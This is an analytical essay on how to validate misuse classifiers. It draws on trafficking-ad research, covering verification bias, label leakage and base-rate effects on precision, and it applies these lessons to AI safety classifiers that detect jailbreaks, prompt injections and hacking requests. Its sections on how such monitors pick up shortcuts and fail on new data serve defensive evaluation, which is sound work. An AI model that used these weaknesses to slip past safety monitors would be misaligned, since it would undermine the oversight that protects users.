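The team tested 27 possible indicators: 15 about the ad's text, six about its emojis and six about its photographs. It drew these from earlier research, interviews with investigators, and focus groups with trafficking survivors, sex workers, police, prosecutors and victim advocates.

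For the text of the non-massage ads, the team used logistic regression, which estimates how much each indicator changes the odds of trafficking when the other indicators stay the same. An odds ratio of 1 means no change. After leaving out unknown cases and incomplete ads, the team had 853 ads from 75 cases. Four indicators predicted trafficking, and two pointed the other way:

| Indicator | Share of trafficking ads | Share of non-trafficking ads | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
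|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number disguised from scraping software | 20% | 4% | 12.7 | 2 to 79 |
| Ethnicity of the person advertised | 33% | 11% | 6.5 | 1.7 to 25 |
| Language suggesting youth, such as "petite" or "playful" | 43% | 34% | 5.8 | 1.7 to 20 |
| Assurances of trustworthiness, such as "100% independent" | 26% | 19% | 5.7 | 1.3 to 26 |
| Language about movement, such as "new in town" | 34% | 61% | 0.29 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
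| Available at all hours | 11% | 16% | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.4 |

The shares cover all the settled non-massage ads, and the intervals are approximate ones worked out from the standard errors that Lugo-Graulich printed.

The odds ratios are easy to misread as changes in probability. About 90% of the settled ads were trafficking, which is odds of 9 to 1. Disguising the phone number multiplied those odds by 12.7, to about 114 to 1, which raises the probability from 90% to 99%. The National Institute of Justice wrote that disguising the number raised the likelihood of trafficking by almost 12 times, which is impossible for a probability that starts at 90%.

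The estimates are also very imprecise. Only four of the 108 non-trafficking ads had a disguised phone number, so a few more would have changed the result a lot. The figures for youth and trustworthiness depend heavily on the model. Their odds ratios are only about 1.4 and 1.5 when calculated directly from the shares in the table, and the model raised them by adjusting for the other indicators and weighting states differently. The disguised phone number is more convincing because its unadjusted odds ratio is still 6.7, but in massage ads it was about equally common in both groups.

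Several popular indicators failed in this set. Movement language was more common in the ads of people who were not trafficked, although investigators often read it as a sign that traffickers are moving a victim around to isolate her. A stated age under 23, prices, rules for screening clients and preferences about a client's ethnicity did not predict trafficking either. Language about whether the woman visits clients or receives them seemed to predict it, but further checks did not support the result.

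An indicator may still be useful even if a study fails to show that it predicts. The odds ratio for ads that offer more than one woman was 3.1, with an interval from about 0.7 to 14, which is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. The National Institute of Justice still counts this among the beliefs that the study failed to support, and a hurried reader could take it as refuted.

The result for photographs needs even more care. Photographs survived for 572 ads, and only 19 of those ads came from cases that were not trafficking. Five of the 19 (26%) showed someone who looked suspiciously young, compared with 45 of the 507 trafficking ads (9%). Five ads are little evidence, and although Lugo-Graulich wants police to rethink choosing ads by youthful looks, the report also asks for more research.

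The National Institute of Justice then reversed the comparison when it wrote that a young-looking photo is three to four times more likely to be in a non-trafficking or unknown ad than in a trafficking one. In fact, 45 of the 65 young-looking photos (69%) were in trafficking ads. Such photos appeared in a larger share of the non-trafficking or unknown ads, but there were far fewer of those ads.

The case files showed, as the ads alone could not, that trafficking victims were on average 2.7 years younger than the age in their ad, whereas people who were not trafficked were nearly a year older than theirs.

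### Who gets investigated

Lugo-Graulich warns against relying on the result for youthful language. Police had long searched for such language when choosing which ads to investigate, so it may be common in the trafficking cases because police used it to find them.

This is a form of verification bias, which arises when the cases people check are not a random sample. Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* explains that in medicine the decisive test may be an operation, which doctors are reluctant to perform on a patient whose first test was negative. Catalog of Bias' *Partial reference bias* describes a lung scan study in which only patients with a positive scan could have a biopsy, so nobody learned how many negative scans had missed a cancer.

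An invented example shows how the bias could affect escort ads. Suppose there are 10,000 ads, of which 1,000 involve trafficking, and that 40% of both kinds use youthful language. The language is therefore useless as an indicator. Police investigate half of the ads that use it and a tenth of the rest:

| | Youthful language | No youthful language | Share with youthful language |
|---|---|---|---|
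| Trafficking ads investigated | 200 | 60 | 77% |
| Other ads investigated | 1,800 | 540 | 77% |

If the police keep a file on every ad they investigate, a researcher who compares the positives with the negatives will correctly find no difference in how often they use youthful language. But police may not open a case when they answer an ad and find an independent adult. The researcher then has to take the negatives from other police work, such as prostitution arrests, where perhaps 40% of the ads use youthful language. Comparing that with 77% of the positives gives an odds ratio of 5, close to the 5.8 in the real study, even though the indicator is worthless.

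The estimate of recall is biased even if the police keep every file. A classifier that flagged all youthful ads would seem to catch 77% of trafficking when it really caught 40%. Its estimated precision of 10% would be correct, since 200 of the 2,000 youthful ads the police investigated involved trafficking. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision generally stays unbiased if the test result alone decides who gets checked, but not if other information about the person also plays a part. Police rarely choose which ads to investigate by one feature alone, because they also follow tips and look at photographs.

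The real data show weak signs of this bias. In Georgia, where most cases began with referrals from bodies such as the state's family services department, 27% of the ads used youthful language. In California and Texas, where stings were the most common starting point, the shares were 37% and 44%. But Georgia had only nine cases, and Nebraska had the highest share, 54%, which Lugo-Graulich does not explain.

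### Why the negatives are not ordinary sex workers

The 144 negative ads also have a selection problem. They come from cases that police opened for trafficking or a related offence but that turned out not to be trafficking, so a woman who has worked alone for years without attracting police attention could not be in the set. Lugo-Graulich acknowledges that police may concentrate on some people because of departmental priorities, prejudice or earlier contact, and that the share of non-trafficking ads is almost certainly far higher on escort sites than in the case files. The sex workers in the focus group strongly objected to how few negative ads there were.

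Collecting more negatives from the same files would make the estimates more precise, but the estimates would still cover only people the police had investigated. A classifier that separates those people from trafficking victims may do much worse on everyone else.

The positives and negatives also came from different places. California supplied 47% of the non-massage ads but only two of the 41 sex workers listed under a "not trafficking" outcome, while Nebraska and Texas supplied 37 of them. Movement language appeared in 32% of Californian ads and 61% of Nebraskan ones, so its apparent link with ordinary sex work could partly reflect differences between states. The model gave the states different weights but did not compare ads within each state.

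The massage ads are worse in this respect. Most of the positives came from New York, New Mexico and Oregon, while DeAngelo's collection had only one or two negatives for each of those states, so at least 30 of the 36 negatives must have come from elsewhere.

Lugo-Graulich suggests working with sex workers' rights groups to collect more negatives. This would reach people the police never met, but it would not be easy. Many of the sex workers the team invited to its focus groups were reluctant to take part, and some stopped replying.

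### Job ads that charities verified

Siraj and colleagues used casework from two anti-slavery organisations, Causeway in Britain and Migration Dristi in Nepal and Bangladesh, instead of police files. Their 164 positives are job ads that led people into forced labour. In each case, a victim had answered the ad and got the job, the conditions had then met the international definition of forced labour, and the case record included the original ad.

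This is strong evidence about what happened after someone answered the ad, but outsiders can't examine it. The charities withheld case files and testimony to protect victims, and Siraj and colleagues could not document how the charities verified each case. The set also leaves out victims who never reached a charity.

The 300 negatives come from employers whom the charities' experts had vetted for reputation and compliance with regulations. Nobody followed up the people who took those jobs. The positives were therefore labeled by outcome but the negatives by reputation, and the Catalog of Bias definition of verification bias covers such a difference in standards.

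Siraj and colleagues trained their models on 371 of the ads and tested them on the other 93, of which 33 were deceptive. The best model reached an area under the curve of 0.994, meaning it would score a random deceptive ad above a random legitimate one 99.4% of the time. A simpler version caught all 33 deceptive ads. An analyst with time to read only 33 ads would find 30 deceptive ones by following this version's ranking, compared with 16 by ranking the ads on a count of suspicious keywords.

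These results depend on how comparable the two groups are. Siraj and colleagues write that the groups share the same industries, routes and skill levels. Yet 49% of the deceptive ads mentioned visas or sponsorship and 29% mentioned work permits, compared with 4% and none of the legitimate ads. They explain that legitimate employers were advertising domestic jobs. If so, the groups did not share the same routes, and the model may partly have learned to tell jobs abroad from jobs at home. A mention of visas was its third most important feature.

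The most important feature was a readability score based on the length of words and sentences. Reputable employers can afford good copywriters, but a small farm or care home may write as simply as a trafficker. Siraj and colleagues admit that their choice of negatives may make the two groups look easier to separate than they would be in use. A fairer test would add honest small employers who recruit abroad for the same jobs.

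Some popular warning signs also failed to identify deceptive ads. Urgent language appeared in 38% of the legitimate ads and 27% of the deceptive ones, and spelling mistakes did not distinguish the groups. But these findings depend on the same unusually respectable set of legitimate ads, so they don't show that urgent language is harmless.

### Where an AI company can find evidence

An AI company can collect several kinds of outside evidence, and each has a different weakness:

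| Source | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own investigation | Links from the account to websites, malware or other accounts | Investigators start from the flag and may look for confirmation |
| Other platforms | Whether the user sent the scam messages or received the money | The other company may be relying on a classifier too |
| Victims | That harm occurred | They seldom know whether AI played a part |
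| Police | What a search or an interview turned up | They may take months to reply, or never do so |
| Convictions | Guilt, to a high standard | They take years, and plea bargains change the offence |
| Admissions | What the user intended | Boasts and fiction can look like admissions |

An admission to the police or in an appeal against a ban counts as outside evidence, though someone who appeals has a reason to lie. An admission in the flagged conversation does not count, because it was part of the classifier's input.

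Anthropic already collects some of this material. It compared its findings on a Russian espionage operation with public reporting about the group Midnight Blizzard, and noted that Microsoft had published a report on the same method of stealing data from hotel guests. After finding criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group, it contacted government authorities, industry partners and victims to help repair the damage. Those contacts could also tell Anthropic whether its classifiers had been right, if it asked them and kept the answers in a form it could compare with the original flags.

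Police feedback will usually concern the most alarming users, since those are the ones a company refers. If the police confirm 60% of referrals, it doesn't follow that 60% of all flags are correct.

### Writing down the standard of proof

The company should decide what counts as enough evidence before it looks at any cases. The escort-ad researchers required evidence for every element of the legal definition, and a company can do the same. For fraud, the standard might require evidence that:

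1. somebody tried to get money by deception;
2. material from the flagged conversation played a part in it;
3. the person using the account at the time knew what it was for.

Proof that a user committed fraud would not be enough, because the user may also have asked the chatbot for recipes or shared the account with a relative. The second requirement keeps the company from repeating the mistake with the Texas ads, where one victim's case determined the label for everybody's ads.

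The standard also has to specify a level of certainty. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. A strict standard produces more reliable positives, but they will tend to be the most blatant cases, which are probably the easiest for a classifier to catch. Recording the level of certainty for each case would let the company calculate its results under both standards.

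Labeling a case as innocent needs its own standard of evidence. A lack of evidence against someone is not enough, because the negatives would then include every offender the investigators failed to catch.

The people who judge the evidence should not see the classifier's score. Where possible, one person should collect the outside evidence and another should decide the case without reading the flagged conversation. Two people should judge some of the same cases independently to check whether the standard is clear. The escort-ad team tested agreement between coders only on ads from New Mexico, New York and Oregon, where it had no case files, so it couldn't tell whether two researchers would have read a file the same way.

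### Keeping an unresolved class

Some prosecutors told Lugo-Graulich's team that nobody can ever be sure a case is free of trafficking. Others who worked on such cases suggested using only two labels, positive and undetermined. The team kept a separate "no" label for files that showed trafficking was absent. Without it, the team would have had no negative cases to test the indicators against.

Keeping the unknown cases separate was just as important. Of the 191 non-massage ads with an unknown outcome, 22% had a disguised phone number, much like the trafficking ads, but 66% had movement language, much like the non-trafficking ads. A disguised number was the strongest predictor in the study. Counting the unknown ads as non-trafficking would have raised the share of non-trafficking ads with a disguised number from 4% to 15%, and the predictor would have lost most of its advantage.

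An AI company will probably have a larger share of unresolved cases, because it can't search a house or compel a witness. It should record why each case remained unresolved. If most of these cases involve accounts that used a false name and a stolen card, rather than accounts whose owners didn't reply to an email, offenders are probably over-represented among them.

### Finding people who are innocent but look guilty

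Negatives are most useful when they resemble offenders. Users who only ask about cooking are easy to tell from fraudsters, so adding thousands of them as negatives would improve a classifier's test score without showing whether it works on difficult cases.

For hacking, the company could recruit professional security testers; for fraud, bank investigators and people who train staff to recognise scams; and for planned violence, crime novelists. With their consent, it could check which of their past conversations its classifier had flagged. Past conversations are better than staged ones because people who know they are in a test may write differently.

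Their profession doesn't prove their innocence. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into. A company that treated everyone who earns such rewards as innocent would have put this person among its negatives. A contract that names the system and the dates, together with confirmation from the client, would be better evidence, as would a novelist's draft that contains the scene.

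The innocent people and the offenders should also come from the same countries, languages, products and months wherever possible. If most of the confirmed hackers write in Russian and all of the security testers write in English, the classifier can pass the test by recognising the language.

Volunteers will still be unrepresentative, because they chose to let a company read their conversations. Testing a classifier on those conversations can show that it often mistakes security testers for hackers, but not how many innocent users it flags overall.

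### Investigating a random share of flags

Companies spend most of their investigators' time on the flags that look most serious. This makes sense for preventing harm, but it biases the reference set. If investigators choose flags that already look like misuse, the share they confirm will probably be higher than the classifier's real precision.

A company can avoid this by picking some flags at random before anyone reads them and investigating each one as thoroughly as a serious case, even if it looks harmless. It should keep these results separate from those of its ordinary investigations and use only the random flags to estimate precision.

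The sample can be small. At the escort-ad project's $5,200 per file, 200 flags would cost about $1 million. The company's costs could be very different, because the police had already done the investigating in that project. The company could sample high-risk categories more heavily if it recorded each flag's chance of selection and corrected for it afterwards.

If investigators can't settle a flagged case, they should keep it in the sample as unresolved rather than replace it, because replacing hard cases with easy ones brings the bias back.

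## Finding label leakage before trusting a test score

A classifier can score well on a carefully built reference set without having learned to recognise misuse. One cause is label leakage, which occurs when the inputs, or the way researchers divide the data, contain information that reveals the label in the test but will be missing or invalid in use. In the forced-labour study, for example, the model may have learned to tell jobs abroad from jobs at home. Such a model would score well in the test but wrongly flag honest employers who recruit abroad.

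People who run a spam filter soon find out if it has learned the wrong thing, because users complain. A company that can rarely confirm its fraud flags may never find out, so it has to look for leakage before it relies on a score.

### When the input gives away the labelling rule

Suppose a researcher labels every ad containing a phone number from a police file as trafficking, then trains a classifier on the full text. The classifier can memorise the numbers and do very well in the test, but in use it will then find only ads that the police could have found by searching for those numbers. An AI company makes the same mistake if it labels conversations as malware requests whenever a blocklist matches, then trains a classifier on the same conversations, because the classifier will mostly reproduce the blocklist.

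Deleting the identifier doesn't always solve the problem. In *IDTraffickers*, Saxena, Van Dijck and colleagues (2023) tried to link escort ads by writing style, since many ads list no phone number. They started with 513,705 Backpage ads from 41 American cities, found phone numbers in 202,439, and grouped the ads that shared a number. Dropping repeated ads and groups with fewer than five ads left 87,595 ads from 5,244 groups, which they call vendors. They then replaced each digit of the phone numbers with the letter N and trained a model to identify which vendor posted each ad.

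The masking left the punctuation in place. When Saxena and colleagues examined which parts of an ad had influenced the model, they found that it recognised one vendor partly by the "@" and slashes around the masked digits. Names and places also stayed in the ads, because the software for finding them made too many mistakes. A vendor's odd way of writing phone numbers is a real habit, and it can help to link two ads that both list a number. But the model would be most useful on the other 311,266 ads, where the software had found no number. The test score probably overstates how well the model would link those ads, because they lack this clue.

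That score was a macro-F1 of 0.87. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and "macro" means that every vendor counts equally. In a second test, the researchers searched the training ads for those most similar to each test ad. If the test ad's vendor had ten training ads, they counted how many of the top ten results were from that vendor. The average share was 88.5%, up from 16.4% before the model had trained on these ads.

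Both results measure how well the model links authors. They would be the same if none of the 5,244 vendors were traffickers, because no label in the dataset records whether anyone was coerced. Saxena and colleagues do not claim that all the ads involve trafficking, and they tell police not to treat the model's links as evidence for a prosecution. Still, the name IDTraffickers makes it easy to misread the results as a measure of trafficking detection. Linking is useful even so, since an investigator with one victim's ad could use it to find other ads by the same author.

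### When related items fall on both sides of the split

Researchers usually train a classifier on a random 80% of the items and test it on the rest. This works if the items are independent, but ads from the same case aren't, because they tend to share phrases, photographs and phone numbers.

Take a case with five ads, each of which goes into training with probability 80%. An ad that lands in the test set has four siblings, and the probability that all four land there too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. So the test ad has at least one sibling in training with probability

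1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.9984, or 99.8%.

Out of 10,000 test ads from cases like this, only about 16 would come from a case with no ads in the training set. Even when a case has just two ads and one is in the test set, the other is in the training set 80% of the time.

In IDTraffickers, every vendor in the test also appears in training, because the model can only choose among vendors it was trained on. The test is a fair measure of how well the model recognises known advertisers, but a poor guide to how it would perform on new ones. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge this and planned to try the model on unseen data. Three years later, Saxena's thesis, *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, still leaves tests on a wider range of marketplaces and countries to future research.

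AI companies have similar families of items. One user may send the same request in forty conversations with small changes, and a fraud ring may run a hundred accounts from one script. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its classifier for harmful prompts, describes how the developers kept such families together. They generated over a million training prompts, many of them variations on the same idea, and put each prompt, its harmless counterpart, its disguised versions and all its translations on the same side of the split. A search for duplicates would not have been enough, since a prompt and its Tamil translation may have no words in common.

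### When positives and negatives come from different places

*Always Lurking* (Hundman, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2017) offers an instructive case from trafficking research. It describes a system that gives a group of related escort ads a risk score between 0 and 1. The system was part of Memex, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA paid for new tools to search the web. The positives were ads that the researchers retrieved by matching phone numbers and other identifiers to past and current cases shared by police forces, some of them only suspected trafficking.

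Negatives were harder to get. Experts hired by the programme labelled some, but too few. The team therefore drew groups of ads at random from its collection and labelled them all negative, on the assumption that trafficking is rare. Even if that is true, the two classes now differed in ways that had nothing to do with trafficking:

| Bias | How it can arise | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Positives come from the areas of the police forces that helped, negatives from everywhere | Remove place names, or draw more negatives from the same areas |
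| Website | Backpage supplied 51.6% of the positive ads and 44.8% of the negative ones | Draw more negatives until the shares match |
| Group size | Some groups contain far more ads than others | Choose negative groups of similar size to the positive ones |
| Copied text | Advertisers reuse text across accounts and sites, so copies end up in different groups | Group ads by several features at once |

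Hundman and colleagues checked the website bias with a chi-squared test, which gives the probability of seeing a gap this large if website and label were unrelated. That probability was below 0.00001, but with 601,051 ads even a tiny gap would produce a very small one. A rule that called every Backpage ad positive and every other ad negative would be right 53.3% of the time, slightly worse than calling every ad positive (53.4%). This split of websites therefore reveals almost nothing about the label. Single sites within the "other" group might reveal far more, and Hundman and colleagues say a proper correction would need finer groups. Anyone checking for leakage should measure how well the suspect feature predicts the label, because a significance test doesn't show this.

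Location could be a much bigger problem if one city's police supplied most of the positives.

Hundman and colleagues published no scores from before or after they corrected for these biases, so readers can't tell whether the corrections worked. They name the area under the curve as their measure and write that bias "made systematic comparisons and validation of models a difficult task". Scores on their test set would not have settled the question either, because the team had gathered it in a similar way to the training set. Although the two sets shared no ads, a classifier that had merely learned which cities' police had helped would have scored well on both.

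The remedies also have limits. Matching the negatives to the positives corrects only the biases someone has thought of, and it doesn't remove any real traffickers from the random negatives. Removing place names requires software that finds them reliably, and Saxena's team tried this approach but gave up on it.

The police wanted specific clues more than a single score. The team began adding indicators, such as movement between cities, to a search tool that over 200 agencies used. Memex tools contributed to at least three prosecutions. This is good evidence that the tools help investigators search, but it doesn't test the risk score. It also doesn't validate the indicators, since in Lugo-Graulich's case files, language about movement was evidence against trafficking.

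### The same problem in AI safety classifiers

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of this problem in AI safety. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 prompts, to train classifiers for harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label any prompt from those eleven correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time.

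Fomin then tested the classifiers, which use a language model's internal activations, in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset supplies both training and test prompts, the area under the curve was 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, it fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs of one positive and one negative prompt that the classifier ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The area under the curve fell by between 8 and 16.5 percentage points for all four language models that Fomin compared.

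The classifier wrongly flagged about 1% of emails from the energy company Enron, all of which were harmless, when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17% when it had not.

Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because a held-out dataset can also contain kinds of attack the classifier has never seen. When Fomin removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts to the dataset, the score hardly changed, so Fomin does not claim that they caused the drop. For a company deciding whether to trust the classifier, the cause of the drop matters less than its size, since 0.996 would have been a bad forecast either way. Fomin also tried seven standard fixes, and the best improved accuracy by only 0.7 points.

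Child-safety research has datasets with the same weakness. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of grooming research, lists ten studies that used PAN 2012. This dataset combines logs from the chat services IRC and Omegle with chats from Perverted Justice, a group whose adult volunteers posed as children. If nearly all the grooming examples come from the volunteers, a classifier can score well by learning how their chats differ from Omegle's.

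*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a smaller example in one of OpenAI's early moderation models. The model gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its examples of hate were tweets.

### Synthetic positives as a shortcut

Real positives are rare, so companies often have a language model write some. The classifier may then learn to recognise the language model's style. If the positives are synthetic and the negatives come from real users, it could get a nearly perfect test score from style alone. Attacks written by a company's own testers carry a similar risk, because a few dozen employees will have habits that ordinary criminals don't share.

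Generating both classes the same way removes the most obvious source of label leakage. Anthropic did this for the classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One model wrote both harmful and harmless answers to synthetic questions, and the researchers then translated, paraphrased and otherwise varied the text.

Developers can easily reintroduce a difference between harmful and harmless prompts by accident. HaloGuard's training data at first included translations of only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Its developers fixed this by translating the harmless prompts too. They also applied the same disguises, such as role-play and encoded text, to both classes.

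For every type of harmful request, the developers wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary, so that a word like "malware" would no longer reveal the label. This is a sensible idea, but it may have created a new shortcut. The developers wrote the counterparts from nine fixed angles, such as legal, historical and journalistic, and built them around real statutes, court cases and agencies. A classifier could learn to treat any prompt that mentions a statute as safe, and so miss a fraudster's request that mentions one.

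The smaller HaloGuard model has an average F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven public benchmarks. Its developers modelled the style of their synthetic prompts on the training portions of several public datasets, and at least four of the seven benchmarks come from those datasets. Fomin's results suggest that scores on such benchmarks may overstate how well a model works on real prompts.

Testing on real traffic is more informative. Markov and colleagues trained their model on three sets of data and measured each version on OpenAI's production traffic. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision across all levels of recall and would be 1 for a perfect classifier:

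| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled production examples | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples helped the model detect hate, hardly helped it detect self-harm, and made it worse at detecting graphic violence. Labelled production examples helped far more in all three categories.

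Today's language models write much better than the GPT-3 model OpenAI used for some of these examples, but they still have this problem. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had Llama 3 and Qwen models write toxic text, and the models kept using a small set of insults. Models trained on this text to rewrite toxic messages politely did up to 30% worse than models trained on human examples. Those models rewrote text rather than classifying it, but a classifier trained on the same data would have had the same few insults to learn from.

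### Information that arrives too late

Some features exist only because somebody has already acted on a case. An arrest usually stops a trafficker's ads, so "no new ads this month" might predict trafficking very well in a set of closed cases, but it wouldn't help with an ad that is still running. In an AI company's records, a banned account has a short history, an entry in the appeals system and perhaps a note from the investigator. If the classifier receives any of these as input, it will learn to detect bans rather than misuse.

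The Perverted Justice chats contain an example of label leakage. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) notes that volunteers had written comments between the lines of the logs. A classifier trained on the raw logs could learn to spot these comments, which no live chat would contain. The general remedy is to store each item as it was when the classifier would have scored it, and to train and test only on that version.

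The classifier's own score can also leak into the labels if reviewers see it before they decide. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, in which those who saw a language model's suggested labels strongly tended to adopt them. Grading the model against the resulting labels raised its F1 by as much as 0.56 on some labels, although the model had not changed. The annotators were crowdworkers doing subjective tasks, so trained reviewers with a written policy may be harder to sway.

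Reviewers who see only flagged conversations know that the classifier flagged each one, so hiding the score is not enough. Mixing in some unflagged conversations would help, though it would reduce privacy somewhat. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed annotators the model's answer only after they had made a first judgment. This keeps the first judgment independent and still lets people benefit from the model, which in that study caught some examples the annotators had overlooked.

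### Five tests for leakage

A validator can look for all of these problems with five tests, starting with the split because a bad split can distort the other results:

| Test | Sign of leakage | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep each case, account and campaign on one side of the split, and test on later dates than those in training | The score falls well below that of a random split | Offenders changed their methods |
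| 2. Mask names, numbers, links and places, then retrain | The score falls sharply | The masking removed real evidence, such as a link to a scam site |
| 3. Train on the source or metadata alone, without the text | The score is clearly better than chance | Some metadata, such as an account's age, may be a valid clue |
| 4. Test on a source that supplied no training data | The score falls sharply | The new source contains different or harder cases |
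| 5. Compare the classifier with a trivial rule, such as a keyword count | The rule does nearly as well | The task really is easy |

For the first test, a company has to decide which accounts belong to the same campaign. A shared phone number or payment card is weak evidence of guilt but good enough for grouping accounts, because putting two unrelated accounts on the same side of the split does little harm. But splitting by case makes the score less certain. The 853 ads in Lugo-Graulich's main analysis came from 75 cases, so a 20% test set would contain only about 15 cases. Repeating the test with different cases held out shows how much the score depends on the choice of cases.

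If masking makes no difference, the classifier may still be unsound, as the slashes in IDTraffickers show, so it helps to check what text the classifier relies on. Markov and colleagues deleted words from flagged training examples while the model's score stayed high, which cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. They judged that about 97% of what remained was unsafe. The other 3% included stray punctuation and long passages that the model seemed to have memorised.

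The metadata test should cover anything that could differ between the sources, including language, length, date and the number of items in a group. An area under the curve of 0.5 is chance. Memex's crude division into Backpage and other sites would reach 0.53, which is not a concern. A result of 0.9 would mean that most of the full classifier's score could come from differences between the sources.

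Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with hacking is a good example of how to run the fourth test. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. They shared no prompts between training, validation and test, and they kept some kinds of data, including very long inputs and existing jailbreaks, for the test alone. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, a serious weakness that a random split of the short prompts could not have revealed.

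Very simple rules can score well on a test. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same datasets as their training data. A method that only counts words and short phrases was right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two malicious datasets they had not been trained on. Some of that drop could come from a badly placed threshold, since accuracy at one threshold doesn't show how well a probe ranks prompts.

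Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something harmless, changing a question about making a bomb, for example, to one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the prompts. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions of two of the datasets, the probes let most of them through, which suggests that they had been responding to phrasing. A company could run the same experiment on its own classifier with a few hundred flagged prompts, without knowing what any of the users had intended.

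## Estimating precision at the real base rate

Even if a classifier passes every test for leakage, most of its flags can be wrong, because misuse is usually far rarer in live traffic than in a test set.

### The base-rate formula

Suppose a company monitors *N* items. The number of real cases is *N* × base rate, and the classifier flags a share of them equal to its recall. The number of innocent items is *N* × (1 − base rate), and the classifier flags a share of those equal to its false-positive rate. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so *N* cancels out:

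precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If 100 of 10 million conversations involve misuse, a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 innocent conversations. Fewer than 1% of its flags are therefore correct, even though it classifies 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

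| Classifier | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| False-positive rate falls to 9 in a million | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| False-positive rate falls to 1 in a million | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Better recall hardly improves precision, because there are only ten more cases to find, so almost all of the improvement has to come from lowering the false-positive rate.

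A test set is rarely large enough to establish a false-positive rate as low as 9 in a million. When an event never occurs in *n* trials, the upper end of a 95% interval for its rate is roughly 3/*n*. So if the classifier flags none of 100,000 innocent test conversations, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 30 in a million. On the 10 million live conversations, that would mean 300 false flags and a precision of 23%.

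The formula also needs a base rate, which companies don't know. If there were 1,000 real cases instead of 100, the precision of the original classifier would be 8%, and if there were 10, it would be 0.09%. This makes the formula better for forecasting than for measuring, but it does allow a quick check on implausible claims. A company that flags 10,000 conversations for fraud, and believes that at most 100 conversations involve fraud, can't have a precision above 1%.

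### Why precision on a test set does not carry over

Consider a classifier with 80% recall and 80% specificity, which means that it leaves 80% of innocent items alone and has a false-positive rate of 20%. Its precision varies enormously with the base rate:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 5.5% | 19% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 0.001% | 0.004% |

The 90% row resembles the ads from police files, where nearly every settled case was trafficking. Flagging all of those ads would have given 90% precision without distinguishing trafficking ads from the rest. The 5.5% row uses the uncertain estimate for escort ads that Rodriguez Perez cites.

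*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check the references in scientific papers, includes the same adjustment. If 2% of references were bad, GPT-5.1 would be right about 4.0% of the references it flagged. Some DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad references but would have a precision below 3%, because they also flagged more of the good ones.

Adjusting for the base rate does not change which model has the highest precision, because at any base rate it is the one with the highest ratio of recall to false-positive rate. A company can therefore use a test set to choose between two classifiers even if the precision measured there is useless as a forecast, provided that recall and false-positive rate carry over to live traffic.

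### Whether the error rates stay fixed

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had an unusual chance to check this on real data. Their detector scans the price of a stock-market future for sudden jumps, in order to find the moments when official economic news came out. Because the news has official release dates, they could tell which detections were real. They ran the same detector on three sets of dates. The recall and false-positive rates below follow from their counts:

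| Dates searched | Share with real news | Flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% | 90% | No innocent dates |
| First Fridays, for jobs reports | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91% | 68% | 31% |
| Business days 6 to 16, for inflation reports | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18% | 66% | 35% |

Averaging the first two precisions would predict about 95% on the inflation dates, but the actual figure was 18%. A mistake in the detector's threshold made it fire on about 36% of ordinary dates. This error could not show up on the Federal Reserve meetings because all of them had real news. Precision across all three sets was 41%, which does not describe any of them well.

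Huang and colleagues write that recall and the false-positive rate carry over from one population to another, but precision does not. Their data only partly support this. The false-positive rate was similar in the two sets where they could measure it, but recall fell from 90% to 66%.

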